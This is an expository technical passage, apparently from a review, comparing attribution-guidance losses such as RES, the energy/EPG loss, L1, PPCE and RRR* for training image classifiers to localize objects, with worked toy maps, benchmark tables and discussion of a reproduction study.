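GRADIA treats the annotator's mask as correct. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why it often isn't: annotators draw boundaries carelessly, they stop after marking enough to justify the label, and they draw binary masks although attributions vary continuously. In one example, the annotator missed a flower in a photograph of wildflowers, and a plain L1 loss would penalize the classifier for using that flower.

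RES lets annotators mark both relevant and irrelevant places. Let T be 1 on pixels marked relevant, −1 on pixels marked irrelevant and 0 on the rest, and let U be 1 on all marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. For an attribution map A, the loss is

L_RES = max(0, ‖(B − T) ⊙ U‖ − α) + d(A ⊙ U, S ⊙ U)

Multiplying by U removes unmarked pixels from the comparison, so the missed flower adds nothing to the loss. However, the loss also doesn't penalize attribution to background that nobody marks as irrelevant.

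The first term compares the annotation with B, a two-valued version of the map that is 1 where A reaches a threshold and −1 elsewhere. RES picks the threshold at which B agrees with the most marked pixels, and replaces the hard step with a smooth curve so that the optimizer can use its derivative. Disagreements within the tolerance α add nothing to the loss. The second term measures the distance d between the continuous map and S, a softened version of the annotation. RES-G softens it with a fixed Gaussian blur, while RES-L learns the softening filter during training. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) later built RES-G into DeepFuse, a tool in which users redraw the boundaries of a map and then fine-tune the classifier.

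Gao and colleagues tested RES on the man-or-woman task and on classifying scenes as natural or urban. Each task had 100 images for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing, and every method guided the Grad-CAM maps of a pretrained ResNet-50. The results are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, gender | IoU, gender | Accuracy, scenes | IoU, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
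| Baseline | 68.35 | 13.68 | 93.42 | 38.55 |
| GRADIA (L1 loss) | 70.01 | 16.66 | 95.03 | 39.60 |
| HAICS (cross-entropy) | 69.29 | 17.56 | 94.89 | 41.29 |
| RES-G | 71.33 | 22.97 | 95.91 | 45.97 |
| RES-L | 70.39 | 23.60 | 95.53 | 44.64 |

Gao and colleagues implemented HAICS with both positive and negative labels, so it also penalized attribution in irrelevant places. The HAICS row therefore does not measure PPCE.

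The plain L1 loss helped only modestly here. It raised accuracy on the gender task by 1.7 points, close to the standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and IoU on the scenes by about one point. RES improved the maps much more, but the comparison doesn't show which part of RES was responsible. The tolerance was probably not essential, since RES-L beat the baseline at every setting from 0 to 0.3. The paper also proves a bound on generalization error, but the bound covers the combined classification and map loss, so it doesn't show that guidance improves classification accuracy.

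The evidence on very small training sets conflicts. In the GRADIA experiments, a ResNet-18 gained 7.7 percent in AUC with one training image per class and 5.8 percent with five. In the RES experiments, GRADIA and HAICS lowered performance with 10 or 20 training images in total, while RES raised accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two older methods overfit to errors in the masks. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the gains in the GRADIA experiments. The two sets of experiments also used different networks and performance measures.

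## How does the energy loss work, and how do the losses rank the same maps?

The energy loss depends only on the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the object's bounding boxes. It sets no target for any single pixel, so, unlike with the L1 loss, a classifier can minimize it without positive attribution across the whole box.

### The EPG score

The ratio was first used to grade attribution methods. An older test, the pointing game, counts a hit if a map's highest point lies inside the object's box. A method's score is its share of hits, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Because the test uses one pixel per map, a map that peaks on the bicycle gets a hit even if nearly all the remaining attribution lies on the pavement.

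Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, counted the whole map instead. They called their version the energy-based pointing game (EPG), where "energy" simply means summed attribution. In the notation used for the other losses, the score for class k is

EPG_k = Σ_h Σ_w M_k,hw · A⁺_k,hw / Σ_h Σ_w A⁺_k,hw

The numerator is the sum of the positive attribution inside the mask, and the denominator is the total positive attribution. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the positive attribution lies inside the boxes.

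Wang and colleagues used the score to promote their own attribution method, Score-CAM, which resembles Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients. They tested eight methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. Score-CAM put 63.7 percent of its attribution inside the box, Grad-CAM 48.1 percent, Integrated Gradients 44.7 percent, the plain gradient 41.3 percent and RISE 36.3 percent. All eight methods explained the same pretrained network, so the 27-point gap between best and worst came entirely from the choice of method. An EPG score therefore depends on both the network and the attribution method.

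Rao and colleagues reversed this use by keeping the attribution method fixed and changing the network until the score rises. This changes what a high score means. Grading attribution methods by the score assumes that the network uses the object, so a good map should show it. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) warns that this assumption can fail because object detectors may also use regions outside the box, which makes the score a less effective test. An accurate map of a network that uses the background should score badly. In guidance, the training is meant to make the network rely on the object.

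### The loss and its gradients

The energy loss is the score with a minus sign:

L_loc,k = −EPG_k

It lies between −1, when all positive attribution is inside the boxes, and 0, when none is. Let I be the positive attribution inside the mask, O the positive attribution outside it, and T = I + O the total, so that EPG = I/T. An increase at a pixel inside the mask raises both I and T, while an increase outside raises only T. For a pixel whose attribution a is positive, the quotient rule gives

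∂EPG/∂a = (T − I)/T² = O/T² inside the mask

∂EPG/∂a = −I/T² outside the mask

The derivatives of the loss have the opposite signs, so the optimizer tries to raise attribution inside the boxes and lower it outside.

How strongly the energy loss pushes the model to add attribution inside the box or remove it from the background depends on the current map. If I = 8 and O = 2, the derivatives of EPG are 0.02 inside and −0.08 outside, so removing a little attribution from the background raises EPG four times as much as adding the same amount to the box. If I = 2 and O = 8, the derivatives are 0.08 and −0.02. Early in training, when a map may be poor, the loss mainly pushes the model to find more evidence inside the box. Once the map is good, it mainly pushes the model to remove the attribution that remains outside. Rao and colleagues write in one place that the energy loss only directs the model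 on which features not to use. This is nearly true of well-localized maps but not of bad ones.

Each derivative is the same for every positive pixel on its side of the mask. Inside the box, a pixel with high attribution gets the same gradient as one with low attribution, so the loss favors neither an even map nor a narrow peak. However, these derivatives are with respect to the attributions, which training can't adjust one by one. The optimizer changes weights that affect many pixels in many images, and the classification loss acts on the same weights.

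Because EPG is a ratio, the map's overall strength cancels out. The derivatives show this in the example with I = 8 and O = 2, where increasing the whole map by the same small percentage changes EPG in proportion to 8 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.08, which is zero. RRR* and the L1 loss are also unaffected by overall strength, but they rely on normalizing the map, which gives the brightest pixel a special role that no pixel has in the energy loss.

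### Maps that give the optimizer no direction

Like the L1 loss, the energy loss uses only the positive part of the map, so pixels with negative attribution neither affect it nor receive a gradient from it. If every positive pixel lies outside the box, then I = 0 and the derivative for the outside pixels, −I/T², is also zero. The pixels inside are all zero or negative, so they receive no gradient either. The optimizer therefore gets no signal from the loss, even though EPG is at its minimum, the worst possible value. Such a map is probably rare at the input, where even a small box contains hundreds of pixels. It is more likely at the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the map has only 7 by 7 cells and a small object may occupy just one of them.

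If the map has no positive attribution, the energy score is 0 divided by 0. Code that uses the loss has to handle this case, for example by skipping the image or adding a tiny constant to the denominator, but neither produces a useful gradient. This should matter little on a B-cos network, because the contributions add up to the class score. If none of them is positive, the score of a class that is present isn't positive either, and the classification loss is already pushing it up.

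When the box fills the image, O is zero whatever the network does, EPG is always 1, and the image contributes nothing to guidance. RRR* is also constant because it has no pixels to penalize, but the L1 loss still pushes the map toward uniformity. In close-ups, the box nearly fills the image. Wang and colleagues excluded photographs in which the object covered more than half of the image because they considered them unsuitable for measuring localization.

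### Attribution inside the box but off the object

The energy loss does not depend on where in the box the attribution falls. Moving all of it from the bicycle's frame to the pavement between the wheels leaves EPG unchanged. Any preference for the frame has to come from the classification loss, since the frame usually predicts the label better than the pavement does. Rao and colleagues consider this an advantage over the L1 loss, which pushes attribution onto the pavement too. But it helps only if the pavement is the weaker cue. If a shortcut lies inside the box, such as the rider's legs, the energy loss does not penalize attribution to it.

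Rao and colleagues measure attribution inside the boxes with a variant called on-object EPG, which divides the positive attribution on the object by the positive attribution in the box. It requires pixel-exact outlines of the objects. In *"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study* (2024), Sauter, Miletić and colleagues object that this variant leaves out everything outside the box, so a network could put most of its attribution on the background and still get a perfect on-object score. Their alternative, X-SegEPG, divides the positive attribution on the object by the positive attribution in the whole image.

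The three scores are connected. Since the object lies within its box,

X-SegEPG = EPG × on-object EPG

for every image. A map with half of its positive attribution in the box, and half of that on the object, has an X-SegEPG of 0.25. On 100 COCO test images with a single class each, Sauter and colleagues measured averages of 0.35 for EPG, 0.33 for on-object EPG and 0.16 for X-SegEPG, using a B-cos network guided at the input. They take the lower figure as a sign that the two older scores are too optimistic. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can never exceed either of them, though, so X-SegEPG would be lower on any set of images. The better argument for it is that it counts both kinds of misplaced attribution.

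### Four maps, four rankings

A 4 by 4 pixel image with a 2 by 2 box, which leaves twelve background pixels, shows how the losses differ. Maps P and Q each have one bright background pixel. R has only one bright pixel, inside the box. S has the same attributions as P inside the box, but weak attribution on every background pixel. Pixels not listed in the table are zero. Higher is better for EPG, and lower is better for the three losses in the last columns.

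| Map | Inside the box | Outside the box | EPG | RRR* | L1 | PPCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 2, 1, 1 | one pixel of 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.866 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 4 | one pixel of 2 | 0.889 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0 |
| R | 4, 0, 0, 0 | nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1875 | infinite |
| S | 4, 2, 1, 1 | twelve pixels of 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.1875 | 0.219 | 0.866 |

For map P, the box contains 8 of the 10 units of positive attribution, so the EPG is 0.80. The other losses first divide the map by its peak of 4. The background pixel becomes 0.5, and squaring it gives an RRR* value of 0.25. The box pixels become 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which differ from their L1 targets by a total of 2. Adding 0.5 for the background pixel and dividing by 16 gives an L1 loss of 0.156. PPCE averages the negative logarithms of the four box values, which gives 0.866.

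Each of the four measures ranks the maps differently. The energy loss puts R first, followed by Q, P and S. RRR* also puts R first, followed by S, with P and Q tied for last. The L1 loss gives the order Q, P, R, S. PPCE puts Q first and R last, with P and S tied between them.

The most important disagreement is over P and S. RRR* gives the haze in S a lower loss than the single leak in P, although S has three times as much attribution on the background. This is because RRR* squares each pixel's normalized value, so the twelve hazy pixels contribute 12 × 0.125² = 0.1875, while the single leak contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The energy and L1 losses add attributions without squaring them, so both give P the lower loss. Squaring may suit a developer who wants to remove one strong shortcut, such as a colored patch, but it is less suitable for a typical background, where the evidence may be spread over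 water or grass.

This result depends on the size of the toy image. With 16 background pixels at 0.125, RRR* would be the same for both maps, and with more than 16 it would rank P first. But RRR* penalizes diffuse attribution only weakly, regardless of image size. If P's leak were spread evenly over all twelve background pixels, RRR* would fall from 0.25 to 0.02, while EPG and the L1 loss would stay the same.

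Map R has a single bright pixel in the box and nothing outside it, so it is perfect under the energy loss and RRR*. The L1 loss ranks it below P, because R's three dark pixels in the box add more to the loss than P's dim pixels and leak combined. Under PPCE, the same dark pixels make the loss infinite. This may matter in practice. When Sauter and colleagues trained with PPCE using the published code and settings, the loss became "not a number", and they had to leave PPCE out of their study. They did not identify the cause, but zeros inside the box are an obvious possible cause.

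P and Q have the same leak and the same peak, so RRR* scores them equally. L1 and PPCE rank Q far higher because its attribution fills the box. The energy loss also ranks Q higher, but only because Q has more attribution in the box for the same leak. A map with 16, 0, 0 and 0 in the box and the same leak would have the same EPG as Q.

Whether Q is the better map depends on where the object is within the box. Suppose the object occupies only the two pixels that have 4 and 2 in map P, and the other half of the box is pavement. X-SegEPG is then 6/10 = 0.60 for P and 8/18 = 0.44 for Q. The ranking is reversed because half of Q's attribution in the box is on the pavement, which none of the four losses can distinguish from the object using a bounding box.

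RRR* differs from the other measures in how it treats negative attributions. If one of the dark background pixels in P changes to −8, the energy, L1 and PPCE values stay the same, while RRR* rises from 0.25 to 1.06. If instead one of the dim pixels in the box changes from 1 to −8, RRR* falls to 0.06, because the large negative value makes the background attributions smaller after normalization. So RRR* improves when part of the object becomes strong evidence against its own class. The same change lowers EPG slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, because the box loses one unit of positive attribution.

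The rankings describe finished maps, but during training the derivatives matter more, and map P shows how much these differ between the losses. In the next table, a negative number means that the optimizer pushes the attribution at that pixel up, and a positive number means that it pushes the attribution down. Sizes can be compared only within a row, because developers give each loss its own guidance weight.

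| Loss | Brightest box pixel (4) | Dim box pixel (1) | Background pixel (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −0.020 | −0.020 | +0.080 |
| RRR* | −0.125 | 0 | +0.250 |
| L1 | +0.008 | −0.016 | +0.016 |
| PPCE | +0.188 | −0.250 | 0 |

The L1 and PPCE losses push down the brightest pixel on the object. That pixel sets the scale for the others, so reducing it from 4 to 3 brings the dim pixels in the box closer to their target of 1. The L1 loss falls from 0.156 to 0.146, even though the object has less attribution and the leak is unchanged. EPG gets worse, falling from 0.80 to 0.78. RRR* pushes the brightest pixel up, also because it sets the scale, and does not push the other pixels in the box. Only the energy loss pushes up every positive pixel in the box.

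IoU, the other common measure of localization, gives another ranking. It turns the map into a binary image with a threshold, which Rao and colleagues choose on held-out images. If the threshold is a quarter of the peak, the haze in S disappears and all four pixels in the box remain, so S has a perfect IoU of 1.0. P has an IoU of 0.8 because its leak survives the threshold. EPG reverses this order, with 0.571 for S and 0.80 for P. Rao and colleagues prefer EPG partly because it keeps the relative strength of the attributions, whereas the threshold discards the haze that holds 43% of the positive attribution in S. The hard threshold also prevents IoU from serving directly as a loss, because a small change in the map usually leaves the IoU unchanged.

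### Box size and the Energy* loss

EPG scores are hard to compare between objects of different sizes. If a map has the same positive attribution everywhere, its EPG equals the share of the image that the box covers. Such a map scores 0.02 on a distant bird whose box covers 2% of the image and 0.7 on a close-up of a cat whose box covers 70%, even though it localizes neither animal.

Sauter and colleagues observed this effect in a B-cos network fine-tuned on COCO, where the correlation between box size and EPG score was 0.82. They regard this as a bias of the metric toward large objects. Given the arithmetic above, some of the correlation must come from the metric, but large objects may also be easier for the network to localize, and the correlation doesn't show how much each contributes.

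Dividing EPG by the square root of the number of pixels in the boxes reduced the correlation to 0.17. However, a perfect map then scores 0.1 for an object of 100 pixels and 0.01 for one of 10,000 pixels, so the corrected score no longer measures how close a map is to perfect. Reporting EPG next to the share of the image that the box covers would avoid this.

The same correction can go into the loss. Sauter and colleagues call the result Energy*:

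L_loc,k = 1 − EPG_k / (box area)^α, with α = 0.5

The box area is fixed for any one image, so Energy* and the energy loss rank that image's maps in the same order. They differ in how much each image counts in training. There is a case for giving small objects more weight, because the plain energy loss decreases only slightly with early progress on them. Doubling the ratio of inside to outside attribution raises EPG from 0.50 to 0.67 for a map with half its attribution inside the box, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 for a small object that the network has barely localized.

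When Sauter and colleagues trained a B-cos network on VOC with each loss, Energy* gave a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but a lower EPG score. The guidance weight, λ, may fully explain this apparent trade of localization for accuracy. They set λ to 0.5 for both losses. If the area is in pixels, as in their corrected score, then on images of 224 by 224 pixels Energy* divides the gradient by about 32 for a box covering 2 percent of the image and by about 158 for a box covering half of it. Small objects then count five times as much relative to large ones, but guidance as a whole is far weaker. The Energy* run would then be roughly equivalent to training with the plain energy loss at a λ between 0.003 and 0.016.

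The plain run, in contrast, had unusually strong guidance. Its λ of 0.5 is at least 100 times larger than the weights Rao and colleagues used for the energy loss with full annotation, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. Weaker guidance should give better classification and worse localization whether or not the size correction helps. A fairer test would multiply Energy* by a constant so that both runs have the same average guidance strength, and would report EPG separately for small and large objects. Sauter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and say that λ and α need further tuning.

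They also suggest trying losses from image segmentation that may depend less on object size, such as the Dice loss. A common form of the Dice score is twice the overlap between map and mask, divided by the sum of their totals. On the normalized toy maps, this gives 0.94 for Q, 0.62 for P, 0.53 for S and 0.40 for R. R has no background attribution but comes last because it leaves most of the box dark. A Dice loss would therefore bring back the pressure to fill the box, which the energy loss removes.

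## Which loss localizes best, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The same weights that determine a network's attribution map also have to classify the image, so the network can't simply produce whichever map a loss prefers. Only experiments on trained networks can show how well each loss works. In the largest comparison, Rao and colleagues guided classifiers of everyday photographs with the energy, L1, PPCE and RRR* losses. The energy loss gave the best EPG scores and the L1 loss the best IoU scores, usually with some drop in classification performance. Each did best on the measure closest to its own formula, which makes the ranking less informative.

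### The benchmark

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, with 20 classes and 2,501 training images, and MS COCO 2014, with 80 classes and about 74,000 training images. The comparison uses three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own attribution method: input times gradient for the standard network, Integrated Gradients for the X-DNN, and the built-in contribution maps for the B-cos network.

Rao and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on labels alone, for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on VOC and 60 on COCO. They tried three learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the best validation F1 score as the baseline. They then trained the baseline with guidance for another 50 epochs on VOC or 10 on COCO. Most of the results are for guidance at the input or the final layer, and the three intermediate depths serve as an additional test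 on VOC. Each combination of network, depth and loss has three guidance weights:

| Loss | Guidance weights | How the loss combines pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 | Ratio of two sums |
| L1 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | Mean over the image |
| PPCE | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | Mean over the mask |
| RRR* | 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00005 | Sum over pixels outside the mask |

The weights for RRR* are 100 times smaller than those for the energy loss, but this doesn't make its guidance weaker, because RRR* sums the squared attributions of all pixels outside the boxes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so if RRR* were a mean over the image, like the L1 loss, its middle weight would have to rise from 0.00001 to about 0.5 to have the same effect. That is 100 times the middle weight for L1, which partly makes up for the squaring in RRR* that shrinks the contribution of weak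 attributions.

For each loss, the largest weight is only ten times the smallest. A poor result may therefore mean that the loss is bad or that its best weight lies outside this range.

### How the models are scored and selected

The main measure of classification performance is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted labels that are correct and recall R is the share of true labels that the network finds. Rao and colleagues reached the same conclusions with mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a single cutoff for predicting a label.

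Localization has two measures, EPG and IoU. To compute IoU, let B_k be the set of pixels whose normalized positive attribution reaches a threshold, and let M_k stand for the set of pixels inside the boxes. Then

IoU_k = |M_k ∩ B_k| / |M_k ∪ B_k|

where the bars count pixels. The score is 1 if the highlighted area coincides with the boxes and 0 if the two don't overlap at all.

Like the L1 loss, IoU penalizes a map for being more precise than the box. If a bicycle covers 40 percent of its box, a map that highlights exactly the bicycle has an IoU of 0.4 and a map that fills the box has an IoU of 1, although both have an EPG of 1.

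Guidance has two goals, so no single number identifies the best model. Suppose checkpoint A has an F1 of 80 and an EPG of 60, B has 79 and 70, and C has 78 and 65. B beats C on both measures, so nobody has a reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much F1 a developer would give up for a better map. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

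Rao and colleagues build this front from F1, EPG and IoU. For each combination of network, depth and loss, they score the checkpoints from all epochs and all three weights on the validation images, then evaluate the whole front on the test images. If one loss has a higher EPG than another at every level of F1, it is the better choice for EPG whatever the developer's priorities are.

This procedure avoids an arbitrary choice of λ. However, with 50 epochs and three weights on VOC, the front is selected from about 150 checkpoints, so its results may be better than those of a typical training run.

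### Energy leads on EPG and L1 leads on IoU

The energy loss had the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for all three networks, at the input and at the final layer, on VOC and on COCO. With energy guidance at the input on VOC, the networks reached these scores, in percent:

| Network | EPG | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| X-DNN | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| Standard | 55.8 | 69.0 |

The B-cos network also lost much less F1 in reaching its EPG score than the other two did. Its input maps were the best localized before guidance and improved the most with guidance. Each network has a different attribution method, and in the Score-CAM experiments the choice of method alone changed EPG by up to 27 points. The 16-point gap between the B-cos and standard networks therefore doesn't show that the B-cos network relies on objects that much more.

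The L1 loss had the best trade-off between IoU and accuracy in nearly every configuration. The gains were consistent at the final layer, but at the input only the B-cos network improved noticeably. Rao and colleagues suspect that the input maps of the standard and X-DNN networks are too noisy to optimize well.

RRR* had a lower EPG than the energy loss at the same F1, even though their maps look similarly sparse. PPCE barely changed the B-cos input map and made no notable difference at the final layer either.

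In the sample maps, the losses differ most visibly on large objects. For a photograph of a cat, models guided at the final layer with the energy loss or RRR* highlight a fairly small area inside the box, while L1-guided models highlight much more of it. These samples come from strongly guided models, which may have lower F1 as a result. For each configuration, Rao and colleagues chose the model with the highest EPG among those that lost no more than 5 points of F1.

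### Other depths and architectures

Guidance at the final layer improved both EPG and IoU for all three networks. For the standard and X-DNN networks, guidance was more effective the closer it was applied to the final layer, while for the B-cos network it worked well at every depth. At all intermediate depths, the energy loss still had the highest EPG and the L1 loss the highest IoU.

The final layer is therefore the safest place to guide an ordinary network, but its attribution map is so coarse that a good localization score there is less precise evidence of what the network relies on. For example, high attribution in a cell on the bicycle may partly reflect the person next to it.

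Rao and colleagues repeated the input-level comparison on VOC with two other networks to test whether the ranking depends on the ResNet-50 design. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how much information from the other patches to use when processing each one. The energy loss again improved EPG the most, and the L1 loss improved IoU the most. Both networks were B-cos versions, so the results may not extend to ordinary transformers.

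### The cost in F1

In most configurations, better localization came with a lower F1 score. Some standard networks guided at the final layer were exceptions, as were some X-DNNs guided at the input or the final layer. One X-DNN guided at the input gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. Another, guided at the final layer, gained 11.9 points of IoU and 1.4 points of F1.

These F1 gains are weak evidence that guidance itself improves classification. The baseline is the network before the additional 50 epochs, and the guided model is a selected checkpoint. Extra training alone probably wouldn't add much, because the baseline was already the best checkpoint from a long run, but a control run with λ = 0 for the same number of epochs would settle the question. The 1.4-point gain is also reported without a measure of how much F1 varies between repeated runs.

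F1 usually drops because the test images contain the same shortcuts as the training images. The baseline benefits from these shortcuts, while guidance discourages their use. F1 on such images therefore falls when a model loses a shortcut, just as it does when a model loses useful context. When Rao and colleagues tested models on bird photographs whose backgrounds no longer matched the labels, guidance raised accuracy in almost every configuration.

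### What the reproduction confirmed

Sauter and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark on COCO. They trained 18 of the 480 guided models they count in the original design, covering three networks, two depths and three losses. They omitted PPCE because its training failed. They used only the middle guidance weight for each loss and trained each model once, so they describe their results as indicative.

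| Original finding | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|
| Energy has the best trade-off between EPG and F1 | Confirmed |
| L1 has the best trade-off between IoU and F1 | Not testable |
| Energy puts a larger share of the attribution in the box on the object than L1 does | Confirmed |
| B-cos has the best baseline and gains the most at the input | Confirmed |
| Guidance at the final layer improves every network | Confirmed for energy and L1, but not for RRR* |
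| F1 rises for some standard and X-DNN models | F1 rose mainly for B-cos models |

The reproduction could not test the claim about IoU because the published code lacks both the thresholds and the held-out images needed to choose them. Its summary marks the claim as not reproduced because of this missing information, so the result isn't evidence against the L1 loss.

RRR* did worse than in the original study. Its models either scored below the baseline on both EPG and F1 or gained EPG but lost F1. A poor choice of λ could be the cause, since each model was run only once, with a single λ. COCO also has many small objects, which leave more background pixels for RRR* to sum, so the same λ guides the model somewhat more strongly than it does when objects are large.

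The F1 gains of the B-cos models should also be read cautiously. Sauter and colleagues take them as a sign that B-cos maps fit the dataset's features well and respond well to guidance. Another explanation is that their baselines had room to improve. The original study selected the best baselines from runs at three learning rates, but the reproduction tried only one rate per network. If that rate left a baseline short of its best performance, further training could raise F1 with or without a localization loss.

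### Does each loss win only on its own measure?

The energy loss is the negative of the EPG score, so a high EPG on the test images mainly shows that the optimization worked and carried over to new photographs. The L1 loss has a similar connection to IoU. For a map whose values are all 0 or 1, the loss counts the pixels that belong to either the box or the highlighted area but not to both. Dividing by the size of the image gives

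L_loc,k = (|M_k ∪ B_k| − |M_k ∩ B_k|) / (H · W) = |M_k ∪ B_k| · (1 − IoU_k) / (H · W)

For binary attribution maps, the L1 loss is zero exactly when IoU is 1, and for a union of a given size, a lower loss means a higher IoU. Real maps have intermediate values, so this relationship is only approximate, but another loss is unlikely to do much better on IoU.

The benchmark still shows that networks can approach these targets with a tolerable drop in F1, but not which target is right. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which uses bounding boxes to guide classifiers of medical images, argues against training attributions to fill the box because this would teach a model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue, which is like the pavement inside a bicycle's box.

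On-object EPG is the share of the attribution in the box that lies on the object. It is a partial check because it is computed from object outlines, which neither loss uses. Rao and colleagues computed it for the VOC test images that have pixel-exact outlines, and the energy loss scored higher than the L1 loss for all three networks at both depths. The reproduction had the same result on COCO.

This result favors the energy loss for anyone who wants the map to show the object, but the comparison puts the L1 loss at a disadvantage. The L1 loss scores badly partly because it rewards the network for spreading attribution evenly over the box. A network that did this perfectly would have an on-object EPG equal to the object's share of the box, or 0.4 for the bicycle.

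X-SegEPG, the product of EPG and on-object EPG, would be a better basis for choosing between the losses. The energy loss very likely leads on X-SegEPG too, since it leads on both factors. Sauter and colleagues didn't test this directly, and they report X-SegEPG for only one guided B-cos network. That network's average of 0.16 means that 84 percent of its positive attribution was still off the object.

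The reported figures also suggest that object size affects more than EPG. Multiplying the average EPG by the average on-object EPG gives only 0.12. The average X-SegEPG is higher, which is possible only if the two scores tend to be high on the same images. The averages and reported standard deviations imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between them. Large objects are a likely reason, since an object that fills the frame leaves little room for misplaced attribution.

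### Newer comparisons

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three older methods on the same data: RRR on input gradients; XIL, which suppresses Grad-CAM attributions outside the mask; and MEGL, which uses an L1 loss between the Grad-CAM map and the mask. For transformers, Grad-ECLIP replaces Grad-CAM. The data come from ImageNet-S, a 919-class subset of ImageNet, and Saliency-Bench, which builds on COCO. Both have object outlines, so the masks contain much less background than boxes would.

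The localization score is a version of the pointing game, the share of images in which the attributed region overlaps the object. The attribution maps come from LIMA, which searches for small sets of image regions that are enough to preserve the prediction. None of the three methods trains on LIMA maps, so none is scored on the maps it optimized. Each cell gives accuracy and then the pointing score, both as percentages averaged over three runs. CLIP is a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions.

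| Data and network | Labels only | RRR | XIL | MEGL (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 / 45.7 | 62.5 / 47.0 | 61.7 / 46.7 | 61.8 / 47.0 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 41.0 | 53.1 / 41.7 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 / 45.3 | 55.7 / 54.7 | 55.4 / 55.0 | 55.3 / 55.7 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.6 / 76.3 | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.3 / 72.3 |
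| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 / 87.0 | 79.2 / 90.0 | 70.1 / 91.0 | 70.8 / 91.3 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 / 86.3 | 71.0 / 90.0 | 72.7 / 92.0 | 72.7 / 89.7 |

No method localizes best in every case. In all six rows, the pointing scores of RRR and the L1 loss differ by less than the larger of their two standard deviations. So the clear lead of one loss over another in the older benchmark may depend on grading the same kind of map that the loss was used to train.

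The accuracy figures differ more. On ImageNet-S, the L1 loss lowered the transformer's accuracy by 8 points and XIL lowered it by 9, while RRR left it unchanged. Since XIL and the L1 loss both act on Grad-ECLIP maps, the drops may come from the attribution method rather than the form of the loss.

All three guidance methods raised the accuracy of the ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy by using the masks without any localization loss. Replacing the background of some training images with a plain color gave 56.3 percent, and replacing it with the background of another photograph gave 55.9 percent. The network apparently benefited from the masks whether they were used in a loss or to replace backgrounds. On Saliency-Bench, both kinds of background replacement also beat the three guidance methods for CLIP and the transformer. On ImageNet-S,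 they beat all three methods for CLIP but were less accurate than RRR for the other two networks.

The measured improvement also depends on the attribution method used for grading. For the ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, training with RRR, the L1 loss or XIL raised the pointing score on Grad-CAM maps from 37.9 percent to between 48 and 49 percent. Most of that improvement disappeared on maps from RISE, a perturbation method that does not use gradients, where the score rose from 40.3 percent to 44.3 with RRR, 42.0 with the L1 loss and 41.3 with XIL.

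Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar pattern with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They tested two losses on the plain input gradient, one that penalizes attribution outside the object, similar to RRR, and one that matches the map to the mask. These losses raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, while average accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. An IoU-based measure improved less than the share of attribution. The gains were clearer on gradient-based maps than on maps from methods such as LIME, which perturb the image or fit a simple substitute model.

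Dembinsky and colleagues explain the gap between attribution maps and accuracy with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is also the target. This is a good reason to compare losses by grading every model with an attribution method that was not used in its training.

Neither of these comparisons includes the energy loss, so the evidence for its lead still comes mainly from the original benchmark and the partial reproduction. Other researchers have adopted the loss, though. *Attri-Net* (2024), a medical image classifier, uses the energy formula with absolute attribution values, so negative evidence outside the mask also raises the loss.

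### When the background is useful evidence

All of these localization scores treat attribution outside the mask as an error. Sauter and colleagues question this with a survey about six photographs, each of a real car or a toy car. Participants first saw only the car, cropped from its surroundings, and judged whether it was real. They then saw the full photograph and could change their answer.

The survey drew 110 responses. Participants changed their answers 99 times, and about 80 percent of those changes corrected a wrong answer. When asked what had mainly guided their decision, they named the object itself only 24 percent of the time. Sauter and colleagues ask why training should prevent a network from using the surroundings if people can decide when to use them.

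The survey can't show how often this matters, because the researchers picked the six photographs as cases where context helps. Telling a toy car from a real one also depends on scale, which a tight crop removes. Most VOC and COCO labels involve an easier task, such as deciding whether there is a car at all. The participants could also judge whether the surroundings made sense, while an unguided network may use whatever happened to accompany the label in training.

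Even so, the survey gives a fair reason not to make EPG as high as possible. A network with an EPG of 1 has no positive attribution outside the box, even on a hand or a table edge that would reveal the size of the car. A developer who expects such cues to matter can choose a model from the Pareto front with a lower EPG and a higher F1, or draw the masks large enough to include the cues.

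## How much annotation and computing does guidance need?

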